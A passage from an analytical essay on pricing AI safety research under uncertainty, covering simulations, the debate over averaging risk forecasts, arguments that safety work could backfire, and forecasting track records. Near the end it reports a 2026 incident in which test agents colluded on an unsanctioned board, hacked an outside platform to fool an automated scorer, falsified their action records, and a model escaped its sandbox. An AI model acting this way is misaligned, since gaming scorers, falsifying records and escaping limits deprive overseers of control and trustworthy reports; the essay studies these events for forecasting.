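The table changes only the inputs to the formula, so it can't show what happens if the formula itself is wrong. With the S-shaped curve from the section on difficulty, the same 100 researcher-years add only 0.3 basis points to the chance of success, and the price rises to about $1 billion. Switching curves therefore changes the answer more than any adjustment in the table except the one to the baseline. An estimator should repeat the calculation with at least one other plausible curve.

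### Changing everything at once

Changing one input at a time also doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. If the baseline is 0.25%, adoption is 10%, the stock is 200,000 and the upper limit is 10 billion, the price is about $460 billion per basis point. That combination is unlikely, and a Monte Carlo simulation can estimate how unlikely it is by drawing every input from a range.

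*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends starting from a very rough lower and upper bound for each input. It suggests a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) for quantities with no upper limit, and a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities. The ranges can be wide, because high draws for one input often coincide with low draws for another. For example, if four independent lognormal inputs each have a 90% range that spans a factor of 10, the product of their upper bounds is 10,000 times the product of their lower bounds, but the 90% range for their product spans only a factor of 100.

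If each input has only a few possible values, we can list every combination by hand. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 0.25% or 25%, adoption 10% or 90%, and the stock 8,000 or 200,000. The three are independent, and the other inputs keep their starting values.

| Baseline | Adoption | Stock | Reduction, in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 8,000 | 1.84 | $11 million |
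| 25% | 10% | 8,000 | 0.20 | $98 million |
| 25% | 90% | 200,000 | 0.074 | $270 million |
| 0.25% | 90% | 8,000 | 0.018 | $1.1 billion |
| 25% | 10% | 200,000 | 0.0082 | $2.4 billion |
| 0.25% | 10% | 8,000 | 0.0020 | $9.8 billion |
| 0.25% | 90% | 200,000 | 0.00074 | $27 billion |
| 0.25% | 10% | 200,000 | 0.00008 | $243 billion |

The baseline accounts for 58% of the variance in the logarithm of these prices, the stock for 28% and adoption for 13%. Someone with a week to improve the inputs should probably spend most of it on the baseline and the stock.

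### Which average to use

The median price in the table is about $1.8 billion per basis point, and the mean is $35 billion. A donor who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should average the reductions rather than the prices, as with SoGive's benchmark for technical safety work. The average reduction is 0.27 basis points for $20 million, or $75 million per basis point.

The least favourable combination of assumptions contributes 86% of the mean price, but if that combination is true, a donor loses only $20 million, however large the price looks. The median does not reflect how much better the best outcomes are than the middling ones.

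In SoGive's benchmark, the price per basis point has a median of $27 million, a mean of $94 billion and a standard deviation of about $70 trillion, or 750 times the mean. Another run of the same simulation could therefore give a very different mean, which makes it too unstable to quote. The median, unlike the mean, can be converted between dollars per basis point and basis points per dollar by taking the reciprocal. *Thresholds* gives a median of 0.0374 basis points per million dollars, and one divided by 0.0374 is 26.7, the median price in millions of dollars.

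The average reduction has a weakness too, because 86% of it comes from the single most favourable combination in the table. If that combination had a one in 16 chance instead of one in eight, the expected reduction would fall by almost half, and nobody has the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes an ambiguity-averse donor, who prefers bets whose probabilities rest on good evidence. Such a donor would rate this programme lower even if its average looked excellent. A donor who only wants to lower the risk as much as possible has no reason to do so, but should still report how much of the average depends on the best few cases.

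### Inputs that move together

The list of eight combinations assumes that the inputs are independent. The next table keeps the same values, each still equally likely, but makes two of the inputs correlated.

| Relationship between the inputs | Expected reduction, in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.27 | $75 million |
| Adoption is 10% if the baseline is 25%, and 90% if it is 0.25% | 0.058 | $345 million |
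| Adoption is 90% if the baseline is 25%, and 10% if it is 0.25% | 0.48 | $42 million |
| The stock is 8,000 if the baseline is 25%, and 200,000 if it is 0.25% | 0.51 | $39 million |

Each relationship has a plausible explanation. Careless developers could make the world dangerous and also refuse to adopt safety methods. Alternatively, obvious danger could frighten developers into adopting methods that work. If powerful AI arrives early, the risk may be high because little research has been done. The price varies about ninefold between these cases, even though every input has the same range and average in all of them. Most simulations draw each input separately by default, which amounts to choosing the first row without giving a reason.

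### The claim that uncertainty dissolves the risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if AGI were built. Bates entered the contest with *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which estimated the probability at 1.6%, based on the existing beliefs of people who were worried about AI.

Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for six steps like Carlsmith's, assuming someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answer for each step gave 18.7%. Bates then applied a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to estimate whether alien civilisations exist. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers,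 and repeated this 5,000 times.

About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or more. Most were low because one low draw reduces the product more than a high draw can offset. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that the risk is frightening if we don't.

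The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, found by converting each result to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. The simple mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.7%. Much of the reaction to the essay was about which mean to use. One commenter, who worked at the FTX Foundation, gave an example with two coins. One coin is fair, the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you win only if both land heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you don't know which, so your overall chance is 25%. At that chance, a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so anyone who used it would turn the bet down.

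Bates replied that there are sound reasons to combine forecasts this way, and that the essay was mainly about the whole distribution. There is some evidence that the geometric mean works well for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. But when someone is unsure which of several worlds they live in, the probability of catastrophe is the simple average over those worlds. If research removes the same share of the risk in every world, its expected effect also depends on that average.

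Another commenter objected to mixing one person's answers with another's. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.6%, because it treats each person's answer on one step as unrelated to their answers on the others. But somebody who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. Bates had acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

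After a commenter suggested a check, Bates multiplied each respondent's six answers together and averaged the products. The table shows how each choice affects the estimate and the price in the completed example.

| How the survey answers are combined | Risk | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers, simple mean | 17.3% | $70 million |
| Answers mixed between people, simple mean | 9.7% | $126 million |
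| Each person's own answers, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | $530 million |
| Answers mixed between people, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | $760 million |

Bates thought an error of this size from mixing the answers mattered little when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. The choice of mean makes a larger difference. For pricing research, 17.3% seems the best summary of what these people believed, and is slightly above the Future Fund's figure. The 1.6% is also sensitive to a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

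The essay's practical advice is more robust than its headline claim. Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 25% or 0.25%, and a funder could learn which before paying for the $20 million programme. Funding it only if the baseline were 25% would save an average of $10 million and give up just 1% of the expected reduction. Learning the answer would therefore be worth almost half the programme's budget. Real evidence is worth much less, since even the best questions the Forecasting Research Institute found would barely narrow the gap between the two camps by 2030.

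The commenter who gave the coin example also cautioned that dividing the future into safe and dangerous worlds helps only if the division is based on something the funder can't change. If three-quarters of experts think alignment is hopeless because careless companies will be able to build AGI, that doesn't justify giving up on three-quarters of worlds, because a funder might be able to stop those companies from building it.

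### The argument that safety work makes failure worse

Everything so far assumes that the programme lowers the risk if it does anything at all. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that it does the opposite. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, since a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

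- A safety failure will certainly happen, where a failure might mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, which is an optimist's reason for rejecting the claim that failure is certain. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices and get harder to improve as they approach perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would pull ahead at some point, and by then the systems would be more powerful.

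Another reply is that people can limit the damage from a failure. The philosophers answer that this relies on the same fallible people, and that some damage is irreversible. But they accept that some measures both prevent failures and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber hold on and give her something to grab if she fell. Such measures could be worthwhile even if they let her climb higher.

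Others might object to focusing on the first failure, because a serious accident could teach people more than a minor one, or because AI could do enough good beforehand to outweigh the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues think both objections are too speculative to rely on, but they have no decisive argument against someone who expects a large first failure to end dangerous development for good. They also concede that the matter becomes complicated if a final catastrophe is coming anyway, because preventing smaller disasters before it might then be worthwhile.

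The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that AI is certain to have a serious failure at some point. Let q be the chance that AI ever has a serious failure and x the chance that the first one is an existential catastrophe. Ignoring later failures, the risk of existential catastrophe is q × x. Suppose q is 100% and x is 25%. If safety research raises x to 30% by delaying the failure, the risk rises from 25% to 30%. But if the research also lowers q to 80%, the risk falls to 24%. In this example, research reduces the risk if it brings q below about 83%. The premise rules this out by fixing q at 100%, which is hard to defend for every possible future, including those where people stop building more powerful systems.

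The second premise is also weaker if only an existential catastrophe counts. Cappelen and colleagues note that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is capable enough that a failure might be fatal to humanity. If the first serious failure without alignment research could already destroy humanity, a later failure would not be much worse.

Most estimates leave out the fact that small accidents can serve as warnings. Research that prevents them may remove a reason for caution while leaving the larger danger in place. This applies more to patches for visible misbehaviour than to methods for finding hidden goals, because those methods would produce more warnings.

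### Pricing a chance of harm

A small side effect can cancel a small benefit. The completed example lowers a 25% risk by 0.41 basis points, so anything that raised the risk from 25% to 25.0041% would undo it. Speeding up AI could have this effect. If the field does 4,000 researcher-years of work a year just before the deadline, a programme that brought powerful AI forward by nine days would remove as much research from the stock as it added. It is hard to imagine a theoretical paper doing that, but a technique that makes AI products much easier to sell could easily do it.

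*a brief list of ways ai safety efforts could be net negative* includes this risk. It also warns that weak research could create a false sense of security, attempts to control AI systems could make them hostile, and activism could turn people against the cause. The list quotes Holden Karnofsky, who pointed out that alignment research influences policy by showing how solvable the problem looks. Its author dismisses some other worries, such as that stories about AI doom in the training data will make models dangerous, because later training strongly affects how models behave. The author puts the chance that AI safety work has been good overall at "maybe 60%", and would readily change that number. Karnofsky still thinks the work is worth doing, but says that the odds of an action doing good are generally worse than 51 to 49.

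These are guesses about whether the effect is good, not about how large the harm would be compared with the benefit. The table shows the completed example under several combinations of the two, assuming that the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.41 basis points if it does good.

| Chance that the effect is good | Harm compared with benefit | Expected reduction, in basis points | Cost per basis point |
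|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.41 | $49 million |
| 70% (Rethink Priorities' default) | 30% as large | 0.25 | $80 million |
| 60% | Equal | 0.08 | $244 million |
| 51% | Equal | 0.008 | $2.4 billion |
| 60% | Twice as large | −0.08 | None, since the risk rises |

Lowering the probability that the research helps from 100% to 60% shrinks the estimated benefit as much as cutting the adoption probability from 50% to 10%, and lowering it to 51% shrinks the benefit by another factor of ten. An estimator who is this unsure of the sign will learn little by refining the other inputs. The price per basis point is also misleading when some outcomes are negative. A project that raises the risk by 0.41 basis points has a price of minus $49 million per basis point, so a program that sorts projects from cheapest to most expensive would rank it ahead of every project that lowers the risk. A simulation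 that allows for harm should therefore report basis points per million dollars.

*Assessment of AI safety agendas* proposes that the usual comparison of how large, neglected and solvable a problem is should also include uncertainty about whether the work would help or harm. This is most useful if it leads a funder to investigate before paying. If the programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and otherwise raises it by the same amount, funding it without investigating lowers the risk by an expected 0.08 basis points. A funder who could find out first whether a project would help or harm, and decline the harmful ones, would lower the risk by an expected 0.25 basis points, three times as much, while spending only $12 million on average.

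## Checking the inputs against what has happened

Nobody can check whether a programme lowered the risk by 0.41 basis points, because almost any estimate is consistent with either a catastrophe or none. Some of the inputs are easier to check. An evaluator can count the people in the field, see what a researcher-year costs, watch how fast AI improves and find out whether developers use a method. An evaluator can also check the baseline risk indirectly, by watching for events that forecasters have said would make them raise or lower their estimates.

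### How forecasts of AI progress have done

Timelines have the longest record of any input. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

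| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
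| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still too low. One reason is that progress sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed it would partly return to the older, slower trend. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

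Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after seeing the results. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids that problem, because its 169 participants answered a fixed set of questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened in AI.

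| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology. For example, they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. An estimator without a strong reason to expect a change could also use the trend for the timeline.

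Forecasters have also expected AI progress too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. By their measures, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75% after seeing data up to July 2026. That transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65%, or from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%, if the latter is counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025. Open Philanthropy (2023) also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. Moving every date earlier could therefore be an overcorrection.

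### Whether these errors discredit the risk estimates

The superforecasters who underestimated AI progress also gave some of the lowest estimates of AI risk, which may be a reason to trust those estimates less. In the tournament, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. An estimator who starts with equal confidence in the two groups would average these to get a baseline of 1.7%. The experts gave the four AI results 2.5 times as much probability on average as the superforecasters did, which would raise confidence in the experts from 50% to 72% and the baseline to 2.3%. Faster progress in language models explains all four results, so they are not independent tests. Treating them as independent would raise the factor to 65 and the baseline to 3.0%.

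This calculation assumes that people who forecast AI progress well also judge its dangers well, but in the tournament the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Many of the sceptics' arguments also have little to do with test scores, so someone who was wrong about the date of an Olympiad medal could still be right about them. Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the likelihood that humans would defend themselves.

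On the other hand, whether AI could overcome human defences depends partly on its abilities, which the sceptics have underestimated so far. Their risk estimates also depend on their timelines. In a survey after the tournament, when forecasters were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

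A superforecaster who is now sure that AGI will arrive by 2070 should therefore use a baseline nearer 1%. In the previous section's example, that lowers the price from $5.4 billion per basis point to $1.2 billion. If early arrival also means that only 8,000 researcher-years have accumulated by the deadline instead of 20,000, the price falls to about $0.5 billion. Correcting the timeline can thus lower the price by a factor of 11, even if nobody's view of how dangerous AGI would be changes.

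These answers are not fully consistent. If the risk is 1% given AGI by 2070 and 0.225% overall, the chance of AGI by then can be at most 22.5%. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. Different definitions and the use of medians may explain the gap, or the question may have made people take the danger more seriously.

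The most defensible correction is to update the probability that AGI arrives by a given date and leave the risk of catastrophe given AGI unchanged until there is evidence about that risk. The incidents of July 2026 may be such evidence.

### Two warning signs

The conditional trees study included questions about deceptive and power-seeking AI, which its forecasters had said would change their estimates of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues wrote detailed criteria for both. The deception question resolves positively if at least one of these happens by 2030:

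- A system from one of the top three AI companies does something its designers did not intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator reports that it deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or deployers. Passive concealment counts.
- An unintended action by such a system does at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan from people or deceiving them about it.
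- A top AI company publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively, or something equivalent.

The answer to the power-seeking question is "yes" only if developers try to disable or destroy one of their own systems by 2050. The system must have cost at least $5 million and first shown at least one of several behaviours, such as hacking, manipulating people or getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it.

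### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications.

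The incident appears to meet the power-seeking criteria. The agents hacked an outside company even though, as METR found, they recognised that this was beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI (2026) said that it then "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model involved, which almost certainly cost more than $5 million, since it was a highly capable model from a leading company. The criteria make no exception for tests like this one, in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and asked the agents to hack something else.

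Whether it meets the deception criteria is less clear. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended, which satisfies the first part of the inquiry condition. The detailed evidence of deception comes from METR, which is neither the developer nor a regulator, although OpenAI invited the investigation and drew on it. The agents were also trying to fool a scoring program, not a person. But they falsified records that people might read, and the investigators did read them. A judge would probably accept this as concealment from the developer.

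### Other breaches during testing

OpenAI described a separate incident the day before it announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused a pre-release model that escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used for testing, and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Escaping a sandbox counts as getting around developers' restrictions, so the answer to the power-seeking question depends on whether pausing a model counts as trying to disable it. The attack on Hugging Face is the stronger case because OpenAI deactivated the model involved.

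Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic later said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Hacking is one of the listed behaviours, but the power-seeking criteria also require the developer to try to disable the model afterwards. A breach meets the deception criteria only if the company, an inquiry or a panel of experts reports that the model deceived people or hid its plans.

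### What the answers should do to the forecasts

The next table applies each group's average relative risk to its average baseline. The results are the updates that the forecasters' answers in the original study imply if both questions resolve positively.

| Question | Group | Chance they gave the event | Risk of extinction before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, by 2030 | Experts | 66% | 16.8% | 18.5% |
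| | Superforecasters | 32% | 0.25% | 0.80% |
| Power-seeking, by 2050 | Experts | 54% | 16.8% | 23.5% |
| | Superforecasters | 38% | 0.25% | 0.60% |

An estimator should not multiply the updates for the two questions, because the same incident may have answered both. Multiplying can greatly overstate the combined update, as the superforecasters' later survey about combinations of events shows. The separate relative risks for the power-seeking question and three others multiply to about 1,400, but the superforecasters' average risk rose only 10.7-fold when they considered all four events happening together.

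The right update may also differ from the one in the table. The power-seeking event came decades before the question's deadline, which is a reason for more concern. But forecasters may have imagined a system that resisted shutdown, and OpenAI seems to have deactivated this one easily.

As of early December 2026, no forecaster from the study appears to have published a new probability of extinction in response to the incidents. McCaslin and colleagues suggested following up when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that, over nine months, members of a regular forecasting panel raised their expectations of AI's impact, but that survey ended in May, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these breaches.

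The closest thing to an update comes from Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, who writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". An estimator can't use this figure as a baseline because it describes how far the behaviour has moved, not how likely a takeover is. Cotra had expected a few agents trying to steal answers, and was surprised by their number, their cooperation and their efforts to alter records. A commenter doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, since hiding information and influencing the scorer could just be useful ways to complete a task. The two explanations might call for different research, so the incident is relevant to which methods would work as well as to the baseline.

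It also gives some evidence about adoption. According to Axios, OpenAI paused training meant for products for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Two weeks is much shorter than the one-to-six-month delays in the adoption table, so the pause is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a method that caused a longer delay. The length of the hold on the largest run would be more informative.

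### Revising an estimate

An evaluator can prepare for evidence like this when making the estimate:

1. Record every input, its range and the reason for it, with the date.
2. Give each input at least one check with a deadline, exact criteria and a named judge.
3. Write down how likely each result would be if the input were high and if it were low.
4. When a check resolves, revise the inputs it bears on, including any that move together, and recalculate the price.

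For the completed example, the checks might look like this.

| Input | Recorded value | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher-year | $200,000 | The programme's accounts after one year |
| Stock at the deadline | 20,000 researcher-years | A yearly count of the field, and the length of task that AI can complete |
| Added chance of a working solution | 6.6 basis points | Whether an outside team can make the method work on the newest models by the end of 2027 |
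| Adoption probability | 50% | Whether two leading developers use it in released models by the end of 2028 |
| Baseline risk | 25% | Warning signs like those in the conditional trees |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | None until the danger is close |

The evaluator should also choose the scoring method in advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo got a pace of 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but across individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They had reasons for preferring the first method, but an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever method gives the more convenient answer.

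Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Using AI is cheaper, which makes it practical to update the forecast for every check each month. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, so people should be cautious about asking an AI how much a warning sign ought to change the baseline.

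Suppose the evaluator thinks the baseline is equally likely to be 25% or 0.25%, an average of 12.6%. The programme then costs $97 million per basis point, just below the $100 million cutoff for more funding. The evaluator picks a warning sign that has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 if the baseline is 25%, and a 30% chance if it is 0.25%. If the sign appears, the average baseline rises to 16.75% and the cost per basis point falls to $73 million. If it doesn't, the average falls to 9.25% and the cost rises to $132 million, so the programme no longer qualifies.

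The second revision is valid only if people would notice the sign. Cotra warns that future systems could get better at hiding what they have done and that companies could play down the problem. If half of the incidents in the high-risk case went unnoticed, people would see the sign 30% of the time in both cases, so not seeing it would be no reason to cut the programme's funding.
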